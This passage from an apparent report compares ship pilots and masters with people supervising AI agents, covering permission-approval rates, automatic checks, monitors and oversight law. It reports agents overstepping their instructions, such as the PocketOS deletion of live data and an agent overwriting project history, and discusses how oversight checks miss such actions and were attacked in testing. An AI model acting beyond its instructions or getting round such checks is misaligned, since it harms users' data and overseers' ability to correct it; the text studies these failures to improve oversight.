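The simulation assumes that the supervisor learns of each error as it happens and that checking reduces later errors. Real supervisors often miss errors. The program also sets only the probability of a switch in a given period, so the model does not cover emergency stops, which Yan and colleagues say may need an immediate override. On the Algoma Verity, the method's most useful advice would have come after the first grounding, when the pilot had just made an error and the ship was not moving.

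Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, deal with a different difficulty, which is that a human who ought to take over may not do it. Call the chance that the human's override goes through *r*, and let *D* be how much would be saved by having the human in control. An attempt costs *h*, so it is worthwhile only if *rD* is at least *h*. Alternatively, the machine can request a handoff at an extra cost *a*, and the transfer is then certain. Combining the two conditions, an unprompted override can be the best option only if

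r ≥ h / (h + a)

With *h* = 0.3 and *a* = 0.2, the threshold is 0.6. If the probability that the human will follow through is below 0.6, the machine should keep control or ask the human to take it.

Banik and Hovakimyan tested the method on a simulated drone that had to descend to a set height. Its average cost was 40.5, compared with 43.2 when the human always flew and 45.6 when the machine always did. A rule that switched to the human whenever the drone was too far from its target did worst, at 55.3. They attribute that result to unnecessary switching, but the rule switched only 0.92 times per flight on average, compared with 1.8 for their method, so the number of switches can't explain it, though their timing may. The human was also simulated, with a value of *r* that they chose, and they tested only one version of the distance-based rule.

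Their threshold is still useful for agents. If supervisors rarely interrupt, the deployer should not rely on them to do so, and the agent should have to ask.

### Object, pause, take over, undo

An agent's supervisor is freer to intervene than a master is. No law gives the agent a right to finish the job, and the deployer can normally stop it for any reason. The main question is therefore when the supervisor has a duty to intervene.

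Voicing a concern is also less likely to satisfy the duty when an agent is in control. Choate excused the master of La Bretagne because the pilot knew the river better and was responsible for the decision, but neither reason usually applies to an agent. A supervisor who types "are you sure about that table?" and lets the agent continue after a confident answer has not done enough if the danger is still apparent.

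The supervisor can intervene in four ways. Objecting tells the agent that something looks wrong but leaves it in control. Pausing temporarily stops it from acting. Taking over means the supervisor does the work, and undoing reverses what the agent has already done. The table applies the rule to each, with invented costs for an ordinary office job and $100,000 at stake either way. The last column shows how likely harm has to be before the action is worthwhile.

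| Action | Cost, *s* | Chance that it causes the harm, *q* | Worthwhile when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | $50 | 0 | 0.05 per cent |
| Pause | $200 | 0.01 | 1.2 per cent |
| Take over | $2,000 | 0.05 | 7 per cent |
| Undo | $5,000 | 0.10 | 15 per cent |

The table slightly overstates the value of objecting and pausing, since neither removes the danger unless further action follows. But a supervisor should pause the agent even on a suspicion too weak to justify taking over. A ship in a current can rarely pause, which is one reason the courts had to choose between objecting to the pilot's actions and a full takeover. The Algoma Verity was an exception during the five minutes it was aground.

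Pausing can be disruptive. For an agent halfway through moving records, *q* might be 0.2, and the threshold would rise to about 20 per cent. Agents that do such work should therefore have two stop commands, one that takes effect immediately and one that takes effect at the next safe point. The supervisor can then choose between them without first working out the state of the job.

Objecting to an agent also differs from objecting to a pilot. Lushington could separate a suggestion from an order because the pilot decided what to do with a suggestion. An agent may treat an expression of doubt as an instruction and change correct work. A supervisor who only wants information should pause the agent before asking.

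Undoing the agent's work should have the highest threshold because it can destroy good work along with bad. Restoring last night's backup removes the agent's mistake, but also every order customers have placed since. Once the agent has stopped, undoing is usually less urgent than the other actions, so the supervisor can copy the current data first, which makes the undoing reversible. If another system is still spreading the error, for example by sending out wrong invoices, the supervisor should pause that system too.

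None of these thresholds helps if the agent acts faster than anyone can react, as happened at PocketOS. Irreversible commands need a built-in pause instead.

### When an agent should refuse or return control

Pilots can also withdraw. The pilot of the Atenas testified that he could do so if he was sure of his judgment and the master did not follow it. An agent, too, should decline a command that would cause serious harm, explain why, and change nothing. It doesn't need to be certain, because refusing does little harm if supervisors can still run the command themselves. But if it refuses too readily, they will start rewording their requests until it complies.

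Agents already call the supervisor when they lack permission or cannot resolve something, and the switching models add two more reasons to return control. After two or three errors close together, an agent should stop and call the supervisor even if it has apparently fixed each one, because it may have misunderstood the job. If the supervisor seldom intervenes unprompted, the agent should ask sooner than it would with an attentive one.

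An agent should not take control from its supervisor. In Banik and Hovakimyan's model, the human can override the machine, but the machine gets control from the human only if both agree. One argument against applying this rule to agents is that a human colleague might not follow it. Suppose a tired supervisor is about to delete the only copy of a customer file and the agent can see that no backup exists. A colleague who saw the same thing might grab the supervisor's hand.

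The agent can warn the supervisor, and the deployer can build in a delay that holds up deletions by both people and agents. But an agent that could lock the supervisor out might do so by mistake, for instance because it did not know that the customer had demanded the deletion. If the agent took over in this way, *M* in the rule would include the loss of the supervisor's ability to correct it, so a takeover by the agent would be much harder to justify than one by the supervisor.

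## Why people who could object stay silent

An officer on a ship's bridge needs no special authority to tell a pilot that the ship has missed a turn, because the legal limits on taking over from a pilot do not apply to speaking. Yet officers who notice an error sometimes say nothing, or say too little for the pilot to understand what is wrong.

This silence differs from two other failures, which are not seeing an error and having no right to correct it. The grounding of the bulk carrier Halifax in the St Lawrence in July 1991 is an example of the first. The pilot had turned too early, but the officer of the watch had only logged the time of the pilot's position report, without plotting the position on the chart, and so did not know that anything was wrong. An example of the second is a junior officer who sees a pilot's error but cannot take the conn. Closer monitoring helps people see errors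 and wider authority lets them act, but neither helps when an officer knows that the ship is in the wrong place, is free to say so and keeps quiet.

### Reluctance to question a pilot

In the 1990s survey by the Transportation Safety Board of Canada, 92 per cent of masters and 81 per cent of bridge officers said that officers were at least sometimes reluctant to question a pilot's decisions. Only six of the 52 officers (11.5 per cent) said they were always reluctant. The 81 per cent seems to count two officers who left the question blank, but the figure is still 80 per cent without them.

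This answer is more believable because, unlike most in the survey, it was unflattering to the officers who gave it, and because 79 per cent of pilots agreed with it. Over 90 per cent of the officers also said that they always or often asked for clarification when unsure of a pilot's intentions, but only 39 per cent of pilots agreed. The officers could have been honest in both answers, because asking what a pilot means to do is easier than suggesting that the pilot is wrong.

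One master thought that officers hesitate when the master is also on the bridge, because they rely on the master's experience and authority. Another master wrote that "we often take the pilot's word as gospel". On the Malinska, which ran aground in Lake Ontario, the second mate did not question the pilot because he did not know what the pilot intended, so a poor briefing can keep people silent as well as uninformed.

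Officers also personally risk more than they stand to gain by speaking up. An officer who objects mistakenly looks foolish at once in front of the master, while one who is right may get no credit, since the pilot can say the correction was coming anyway.

### Ever Forward

On 13 March 2022, the container ship Ever Forward was heading down Chesapeake Bay from Baltimore to Norfolk, Virginia, with a pilot directing its course. The US Coast Guard's investigation report (2022) found that the pilot had spent more than an hour on phone calls and was drafting an email on his phone shortly before the ship reached a turn. He did not order the turn. The third officer noticed that the ship was still on its old heading and hinted at the problem by repeating the heading aloud. The ship ran aground outside the channel and stayed there for 35 days.

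The third officer had seen the error and was free to mention it, but only hinted at it by reading out the heading. The heading was the right fact to mention, but officers read out headings all the time, and a busy pilot can easily take one as routine. "We have missed the turn" would have been much harder to ignore. A hint spares both people embarrassment because the pilot can correct the mistake without anyone having pointed it out. But it works only if the pilot is paying attention, and the third officer was speaking up because the pilot was not.

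The Coast Guard held that any member of a bridge team who sees a danger must intervene, even with a pilot aboard. That is the right rule, but the third officer already had a duty to look after the ship's safety. Repeating the duty does little to address the reasons people keep quiet, so investigators often recommend training.

### Teaching people to speak up

Bridge resource management teaches a ship's bridge team, through training and practice, to share information and challenge errors. The Canadian Board's description includes briefings, debriefings and an atmosphere in which everyone feels free to question assumptions. The idea came from airlines, which started similar courses after crashes in which junior crew noticed a problem but did not press it. A Swedish marine insurer worked with Scandinavian Airlines and six maritime organisations to develop a version for ships.

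Some people in shipping doubted that they needed training in bridge teamwork. A representative of a Canadian pilots' corporation told the Board that a pilot's professional knowledge could bring a ship in safely even without cooperation on the bridge. The national pilots' association and the officers' guild said they were uncertain whether such courses would improve relations on the bridge.

Their doubts have some support. Eduardo Salas and colleagues (2006) reviewed evaluations of the equivalent training, mostly in aviation. Trainees generally liked the courses, but the results for learning and behaviour were mixed, and the studies could not establish whether the training made anyone safer. Paul O'Connor (2011) compared US Navy officers with and without the navy's bridge resource management training and found no significant difference in their knowledge or attitudes. He did not measure what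 they did on a bridge, but a course that leaves knowledge and attitudes unchanged is unlikely to make a third officer contradict a pilot.

The evidence for this training is weaker than one would expect from how often it is recommended. A study of one navy's course found no effect, but this does not show that all such training fails, and serious accidents are too rare for a small study to detect a change in their number.

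In October 1995, the Transportation Safety Board of Canada recommended that the transport department make all ship's officers demonstrate these skills before renewing their certificates. The minister accepted the recommendation, but in March 2026 the Board still rated the department's response unsatisfactory, according to its *TSB Recommendation M95-10* (1995). The department had first expected to publish draft regulations in 2015, and its latest target was spring 2026.

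The Board also objects to how officers renew certificates in the meantime. Since 2017 new certificates have required a course, but officers who renew can count their time at sea instead. By December 2021, 1,403 people had obtained new certificates by taking a course, while 1,949 had renewed on sea service. The department does not check whether that service involved good teamwork, so an officer who had spent twenty years learning not to question pilots could still renew. The Board points out that time on a bridge does not necessarily teach teamwork.

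The recommendation was that officers demonstrate the skills. Given O'Connor's result, the department would learn more from that than from a certificate of attendance. For example, an examiner in a simulator could play a pilot who misses a turn and see whether the officer plainly points out the mistake.

### Approving by habit

People who supervise AI agents can refuse anything an agent proposes, but they usually don't. They stay silent even though the agent does not outrank them and cannot write them a bad report or humiliate them in front of a superior.

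Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs commands or changes files. Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) that users accepted 93 per cent of these requests, and in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) that they accepted 97 per cent.

These approval rates prove little by themselves. If 97 requests in 100 are harmless, a perfectly careful supervisor would approve those 97. Finding out whether people would refuse the other three requires giving them a harmful request to review.

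Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and, partway through each tester's coding session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automatic check, in which a model separately judges each command before it runs, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

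The testers refused only six commands that the automatic check would have let through. Having them review the commands it let through would therefore have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

Anthropic published these figures to justify making the automatic check the default. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than somebody with a live database. But habit and boredom are likelier explanations than low stakes for why they got worse as the session went on.

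*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 64 per cent said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21 per cent for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36 per cent for using the internet or outside services.

Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code were nearly as likely as other developers to often approve some type of action without close review (61 per cent compared with 67 per cent, a difference that chance could explain). Reviewing code does not protect against a command that deletes something, because the deletion may leave no trace in the code.

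Knowing about the danger did not seem to make developers more careful either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent often approved something without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who did not. Heavy users probably hear about more problems and also face more approval requests, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. The sample was not representative, and the habits were self-reported. Even so, the result gives companies reason to doubt that circulating stories about deleted databases will reduce careless approval.

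Some people no longer answer permission requests at all. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions started with them switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and lists user review as a contributing factor in 105. In 80 of those, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking. In 31, some of them also among the 80, the user had approved a request that did not make its effects clear. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

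### Silence and inattention

An investigator cannot tell from an approval whether the supervisor read the request and saw nothing wrong, read it and had doubts, or did not read it. The investigator can at least ask an officer on a ship's bridge what he or she noticed, but a supervisor who has clicked "yes" two hundred times may not remember the request in question.

Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI about times when they had accepted its work without checking it properly. Some had chosen to, and one called it "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness. Others noticed only afterwards, including one who said a reference to a non-existent article had "snapped" them out of it. Several checked less when they were in a hurry or when the agent had been doing well. These people had mostly stopped looking for errors, so their silence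 falls between failing to see an error and failing to mention it.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and likewise found that scrutiny varied with trust, time pressure and the importance of the task. They warn that software should not treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the person may be tired. An agent should therefore not stop asking for approval just because someone has quickly approved many requests.

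Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of checking it, makes people even less likely to object when the output is well presented. The developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found agents' code hard to review, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. A pilot's calm voice had a similar effect on the traffic operators watching the Cosco Busan.

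People do object in some circumstances. Users of Claude Code reject 39 per cent of the plans it submits for approval, against 3 per cent of individual permission requests. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because rejecting a plan may often mean asking for a small change. But a plan describes the work in terms the user cares about, and the user sees it before the agent has done anything.

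Experienced users also seem to supervise differently. In an Anthropic study from February 2026, summarised in *measuring agent autonomy*, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Many people apparently stop approving each action and instead intervene when something looks wrong. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 per cent had intervened because an agent misunderstood the task, but only 34 per cent because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Interrupting works well when an agent drifts off course over ten minutes, but not for a deletion like the one at PocketOS.

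### Fewer and weightier requests

Experienced users say they want fewer interruptions. *Hedwig* (2026), which proposes a way for coding agents to adjust how often they ask the user, includes a survey of 21 experienced users. Eleven preferred to check in at key milestones, and another two only when something risky or unexpected happened.

Cutting the number of requests a supervisor reviews helps only to a limited extent. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests in a session and one of them, equally likely to come at any point, is dangerous. If the supervisor catches 17 per cent of dangerous commands among the first 50 requests and 5 per cent after that, roughly as Anthropic's testers did, the chance of catching this one is about 8 per cent. If a filter approves the routine requests and passes on only ten, including the dangerous one nine times out of ten, the supervisor's chance of catching it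 nearly doubles, to about 15 per cent. The command still gets through in most sessions unless the filter can also block it.

An experiment with people from outside the software industry was no more encouraging. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Ting Yan (2026) had 113 participants supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or refused each action. For the second, a model allowed routine actions and referred the rest to the user. The third first wrote standing rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

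| Who decided what to ask | Requests per person | Unrequested actions approved when asked | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody; every action needed approval | 18.0 | 40 per cent | 60 per cent |
| A model | 10.0 | 46 per cent | 54 per cent |
| The user's own rules | 10.9 | 67 per cent | 40 per cent |

Receiving fewer requests did not make people stricter. Those who wrote their own rules did worst, mainly because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then usually said yes. Choosing "ask" postponed the decision until they were least inclined to refuse.

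The short session had only 18 requests, too few to tire anyone, so the experiment does not rule out a benefit over a long working day. Some of the unrequested actions were harmless. Nearly everybody let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, for example, which few people would call a failure of oversight. Yan also assigned some later recruits only to the group that wrote rules, which makes the comparison less reliable.

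The experiment suggests that a rule protects people best when it settles the matter in advance. A deployer who never wants an agent to delete live data should prohibit it and enforce the ban rather than have the agent ask permission, because people will often approve the request.

### Asking the supervisor for a reason

Software could also make approval harder. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested "cognitive forcing" designs, such as making people decide for themselves before they see the AI's suggestion. These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than simple explanations did, but people gave the most effective ones the worst ratings. Participants in that study chose ingredients for healthier meals. Dissanayake and colleagues mention the technique but don't test it on agents.

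An agent's software could prompt the supervisor to type what a command will delete and where the backup is. To answer, someone at PocketOS would have had to check, and might have discovered that the backups were on the volume about to be deleted. The prompt has to be rare, because people who saw it with every command would soon answer without checking.

The reason should come from the supervisor, because a fluent justification from the agent could make things worse. Anthropic found something like this with its automatic check, which receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they cannot lead the check to a bad decision. When Anthropic included those explanations and the results of earlier commands, the check did worse on cases where an agent had exceeded its instructions. A human supervisor could likewise look at the command and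 its effects before reading the agent's justification.

### Agents that report their own doubts

An agent has no career to risk by speaking up. ai-agent-economy's *Claude Code Auto Mode* reports that, in the same February study, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification twice as often as people interrupted it. Such pauses are useful, since Wu and colleagues found that 57 per cent of developers wanted an agent to pause when its instructions were ambiguous.

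How an agent raises a doubt matters as much as whether it does. An agent that writes "assuming this volume is only used for testing" in the middle of a long log is doing much the same as the third officer who repeated the heading. If the assumption could destroy live data, the agent should stop, state the doubt in the first sentence of its message, and wait for an answer.

An agent can report only the doubts it has. Asked to cancel a user's job, one agent at Anthropic picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. A separate automatic check can object to errors like this, much as an officer of the watch should object when a ship's pilot makes a mistake. Anthropic's check returns control to the person after it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

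The check itself missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had approved. For example, it treated "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic accepts that the check is arguably a step backwards for anyone who actually reviews every command, and recommends that people still review high-stakes changes themselves.

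Developers can improve such a check much faster than a transport department can change the habits of ships' officers. The AI safety company Apollo Research attacked one such check in a short pilot project, and Anthropic then cut the share of attacks the check missed from 12 to 7 per cent.

Someone still has to deal with the objections. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that automatic monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 records of its agents' work each week. People read about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, after other AI systems have filtered and summarised the rest.

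## Responsibility without the means to act

The people at Anthropic who check flagged work by the company's agents can read only a tiny fraction of that work. If an agent's worst error were in a record they never opened, it would be strange to blame them for missing it. The usual explanation is that a person's responsibility for failing to stop an error should match the information, time, authority and tools they had.

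The principle is about fault and does not settle who pays, since a shipowner can owe damages for an accident that nobody at the company could have prevented. Three people from earlier cases show how the principle works and where it needs revision.

| Person and moment | Information | Time | Authority | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Master of the Algoma Verity, after the first grounding | Knew that the ship was outside the channel | About five minutes | Full | A stopped engine and a tug alongside |
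| Master of the Cosco Busan, at 08:28 | Did not know which gap the pilot was aiming for | About two minutes | Full | Full control of the crew |
| Jer Crane of PocketOS, if he was watching | Did not know that the token could delete data | Nine seconds | Full | Nothing that worked fast enough |

The master of the Algoma Verity had everything he needed, so it is fair to hold him responsible for not insisting on a longer pause. The other two can be blamed only for what they failed to do earlier. The master of the Cosco Busan lacked the information because he had never asked for the plan, and he had plenty of time to ask before the ship left its berth. Crane could do nothing in nine seconds but had time beforehand to find the production key on the company's computer and remove it.

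The principle therefore also has to hold people responsible if they could have obtained the means to act earlier and did not. Otherwise an executive could avoid blame by never finding out what the company's agents can do. How much blame Crane deserves for the earlier lapse depends on how easily he could have discovered what the token could do, and Railway had made that difficult.

### A ship's master on shore

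The fullest attempt to write this principle into rules is the IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, which took effect on 1 July 2026. It covers cargo ships steered by software or operated remotely, where the ship's national authority finds the existing rules impracticable or insufficient. The code is not mandatory, and nearly all its provisions use "should".

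Every such ship should have a human master, however much of the work the software does, and the master should have the means to intervene. The master may work from a remote operations centre on shore, but should be on board if anyone else is. Several masters may take turns during one voyage, but only one should be responsible at any time.

When command passes to a new master in a centre, the master should have enough time and support to understand the situation and become fully familiar with the ship before taking responsibility for it. It should be impossible to control the ship from two places at once, and displays on the ship and in the centre should show where control lies. These measures would have prevented some of the unannounced takeovers on the St Lawrence.

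The override for the navigation system should be simple to operate and work immediately. It should also be independent of the system it controls, because a stop command that passes through faulty software may fail too. Summer Yue could stop her email agent only by switching off the computer.

The ship's systems should keep records for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct everything that happened, including the software's decisions. Most office software would need to keep records longer, because a wrong date in a database is easier to overlook than a grounding.

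Under one provision, nobody should give a remote operator a duty that the operator cannot carry out safely and effectively from the centre. If someone does, the first fault lies with whoever assigned the duty.

The code is less convincing on attention. Under it, crew and remote operators should "always be able and prepared to take over" from the software without risk to the task, but research on monitoring suggests that people cannot stay that ready through long quiet watches. The code also calls for operators to have ample time to become aware of the situation before they take control, which is more realistic but hard to combine with constant readiness. A fallback state, which is planned in advance and which the ship enters when it can no longer operate within its limits, partly solves this problem. For example, if the ship can safely hold its position, the operator has time to catch up.

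The chapter on manning also allows each ship only one master at a time, but it doesn't limit how many ships one master may have. If a centre runs several ships, each ship's national authority must approve its staffing plan, and adding a second ship to an operator's work may require a new review. By contrast, a deployer rarely needs anyone's approval to give a supervisor another agent to watch.

In *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, Neves da Luz warns of a "capability gap", in which someone is responsible for a ship but lacks the information, time, authority or means to exercise that responsibility. For example, international law requires masters to help people in distress at sea, but a master on shore whose ship has no crew can do little unless the builders have provided equipment that survivors can use without a crew's help. The code therefore calls for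 such equipment.

Neves da Luz also points out that the code does not determine whether the shipowner, the operations centre or the software's maker pays after a collision. IMO plans a trial period before it makes the code mandatory. According to Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026), IMO expects to adopt the mandatory version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032. For the trial period, Neves da Luz recommends studying near misses and failed attempts to override the software, because a count of safe voyages would not show whether masters could have taken over.

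### The European Union's oversight duties

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its rules on human oversight do not apply yet. They cover "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or judge borrowers. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, disregard or reverse it, and stop them safely. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

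These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026.

| | Autonomous-ship code | AI Act, for high-risk systems |
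|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary since 1 July 2026 | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Who oversees | One human master at a time | One or more people whom the deployer assigns |
| Change of overseer | Enough time to gain awareness first | No specific rule |
| Stopping the system | A simple, independent and immediate override | A stop button or similar procedure that leads to a safe halt |
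| Records | At least 30 days | Usually at least six months |

The Act covers nearly everything in the principle's list of what an overseer needs, including authority, information and tools, but it omits an important item, a minimum time for each decision. An employee with good training and a working stop button could still have only four seconds per case. A court might hold that oversight at that speed is not "effective", but the deployer would have to infer this from that general word.

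Article 14 also expects overseers to stay aware of automation bias. Awareness is probably a weak safeguard, judging by Wu and colleagues' survey of developers.

These duties would not apply to most office agents. An agent that maintains booking software for car-rental firms, for example, does not fall into any of the high-risk categories, no matter how much data it can delete.

### The moral crumple zone

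The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, its human operator can take the blame despite having had little control over it, which protects the reputations of the system and its makers. The title compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, the part that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's main cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but the indicator light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators concluded that the valve was shut and cut back the cooling water. Much of the blame fell on them, although the designers had chosen what the light would show.

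In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* (published by Harvard's law and technology journal), Htin applies the idea to a 2018 death in Arizona. A self-driving Uber test car failed to classify a pedestrian correctly and killed her. The safety driver had been streaming a television show. Uber settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation.

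The driver of Uber's test car had a brake, the right to use it and, according to the NTSB's investigation, probably enough time to avoid or soften the collision if she had been watching the road. She lacked information because she was looking at a phone, so some of the blame was fair. But only she faced a criminal charge, although Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving and had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, relying on that person to stay alert through hours of uneventful driving.

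Elish's examples show that this can happen, but not how often. At PocketOS, most of the public blame went to the agent and the vendors, and the tribunal in the Air Canada case refused to let the company blame its chatbot. Employees who supervise agents are probably the most exposed. Their employer will normally have to compensate outsiders, but they can still lose their jobs over an approval that took half a second. They can also suffer damage to their reputations, which has no cap like the one British law puts on what a pilot can owe.

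### Control that somebody can trace

Philosophers have tried to define when people control an automated system well enough to answer for it. The phrase "meaningful human control" became popular in debates about autonomous weapons, and Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) proposed two conditions for it. The first, tracking, requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. The second, tracing, requires that the outcome can be traced back to at least one person who understands what the system can do and accepts moral responsibility for it.

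PocketOS met neither condition. The company's strongest reason for leaving the volume alone was that it held customers' bookings, and the agent's behaviour did not respond to that reason. As for tracing, no single person had the necessary knowledge. Crane knew that the data was his responsibility but not what the token allowed, while Railway's staff knew what such tokens allowed but presumably did not know that one was in a file where an agent would find it.

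On this definition, a person can have control without approving each step. An agent that works overnight within well-chosen limits could be under meaningful control while its supervisor sleeps. Someone who approves two hundred commands without reading them has much less control, even though each command needs their approval.

The definition is hard to apply in advance. No supervisor can list every reason an agent's behaviour should respond to, and some may be discovered only through an accident. Tracing alone also demands too little, because a person can understand a system perfectly and accept responsibility for it without being able to stop it. Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026), in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, warn of the opposite failure in military use, where people under stress may hand their moral responsibility to a system that appears objective.

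### Duties that nobody can perform

Htin argues that breach is automatic when a regulator requires a person to do something that people cannot reliably do. The law requires someone to notice the rare failure of a system that is usually right, but people are least attentive when they monitor such a system. Anyone who operates the system is therefore in breach from the first day, and the human overseer becomes what Htin calls a "liability sponge".

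The argument runs into difficulty when Htin applies Learned Hand's formula for negligence, which weighs the burden of a precaution against the expected harm. In Htin's example, a doctor must check an AI tool that detects tumours from patterns no human can see. The burden of checking is practically infinite, and Htin concedes that some would therefore say the doctor was not negligent. So an impossible duty leads to automatic breach only if a statute imposes it however great the burden, and in an ordinary negligence claim it may leave nobody at fault.

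In a less extreme example, the fault can lie with the deployer instead of the supervisor. An agent makes 400 changes to a company's software each night. At 10.8 minutes each, as in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, checking them all would take 72 hours, or nine working days, which is more than the supervisor could ever do. At $60 an hour, it would cost $4,320. If unchecked errors cost the company's customers $1,000 a night on average, the formula does not require a full review. But the deployer could make that review unnecessary by confining the agent to a copy of the live system, which would cost, say, $200 a night and prevent $800 of the harm. Failing to do that would be negligent.

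Htin reaches a similar conclusion and would put duties on the companies. Deployers would have to design the supervisor's role around what people can do and train supervisors on failures as well as normal operation. After an unexplained harm, courts would presume the developer negligent unless it could prove that it had followed a recognised risk-management standard. The proposal's weakness is that a developer could have this proof and still sell a system that nobody can supervise.

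The AI Act can also be read to mean that a developer should not sell a high-risk system for a use in which no human can oversee it effectively, because Article 14 makes effective oversight a condition the system must meet. On that reading, the law does not hold overseers to an impossible duty, but authorities would have to be willing to keep some useful products off the market.

### Why somebody should still be named

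Companies would probably make matters worse if they stopped naming a responsible human wherever humans and agents share control. When many people contribute to a decision, each can truthfully say that the others mattered more, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson called "the problem of many hands" in 1980. If a company names one person, an injured customer or an investigator at least knows whom to ask. The named person also has a strong reason to demand proper tools before something goes wrong.

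A person who takes on a job they cannot do may be at fault for accepting it. German lawyers call this *Übernahmeverschulden*, roughly "fault in taking on a task". English law reaches a similar result by judging people by the standard of the role they take on. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the standard of a competent driver, although she could not yet meet it. IMPA's advice that pilots should decline an unsafe passage is a professional version of this rule.

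A person should bear this kind of fault only if they knew, or could have found out, that the job was impossible and had a real chance to refuse it. A pilot can decline one ship and still get the next one, but an employee whose manager assigns them twelve agents to supervise may have to accept or resign.

Such an employee can still report the problem. If they tell their manager in writing that they can properly watch only three agents, and the company changes nothing, most of the fault for missed errors moves to the company. If they keep quiet and sign a weekly statement that they have reviewed all the work, they are also at fault for that statement.

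The company should also name someone who has the means to act to prevent the agent's errors. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, distinguishes a review that only records a rejection from one connected to a control that stops the rejected command. A reviewer whose rejection does not stop the command is a poor choice for the named human. A better choice is the manager who decides how many agents run, what their passwords give access to and how long a reviewer has for each change.

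### How people divide the blame

Fault often belongs to more than one party, and someone then has to divide it. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) tested how the public does this for cars. Participants read about a car that had killed a pedestrian while two drivers, each either a human or a machine, shared control. One drove, and the other monitored and could override the first.

In some stories, the first driver was doing the right thing and the second wrongly intervened. Participants put more blame on the driver who had erred, whether human or machine. In other stories, the first driver was heading for the pedestrian and the second failed to intervene, so both had erred. If one was human and the other a machine, participants blamed the machine less than they would have blamed a human in its place. Awad and colleagues worried that this would make juries too lenient towards faulty automation.

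When an agent makes a mistake and its supervisor misses it, both have erred. If the result for cars carries over to agents, outsiders will tend to overlook the agent's fault, and perhaps its developer's, and focus on the supervisor's.

The tendency may depend heavily on the human's error. Participants in a study by Peng Liu and Yong Du (2022) judged crashes caused by the automation more harshly than crashes caused by the human. Both studies used short written stories, and people who read a paragraph may judge differently from jurors who hear weeks of evidence.

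### The Benavides verdict

One American jury has had to quantify responsibility for a crash in which a driver and an automated system shared control. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to watch the road. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo.

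McGee settled with the plaintiffs separately (Fortune, 2025). Tesla maintained that a distracted driver, not Autopilot, had caused the crash. This defence had worked in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, where the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla (Marquette University Law School, *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*). *Benavides* differed in that the plaintiffs had not been in the car.

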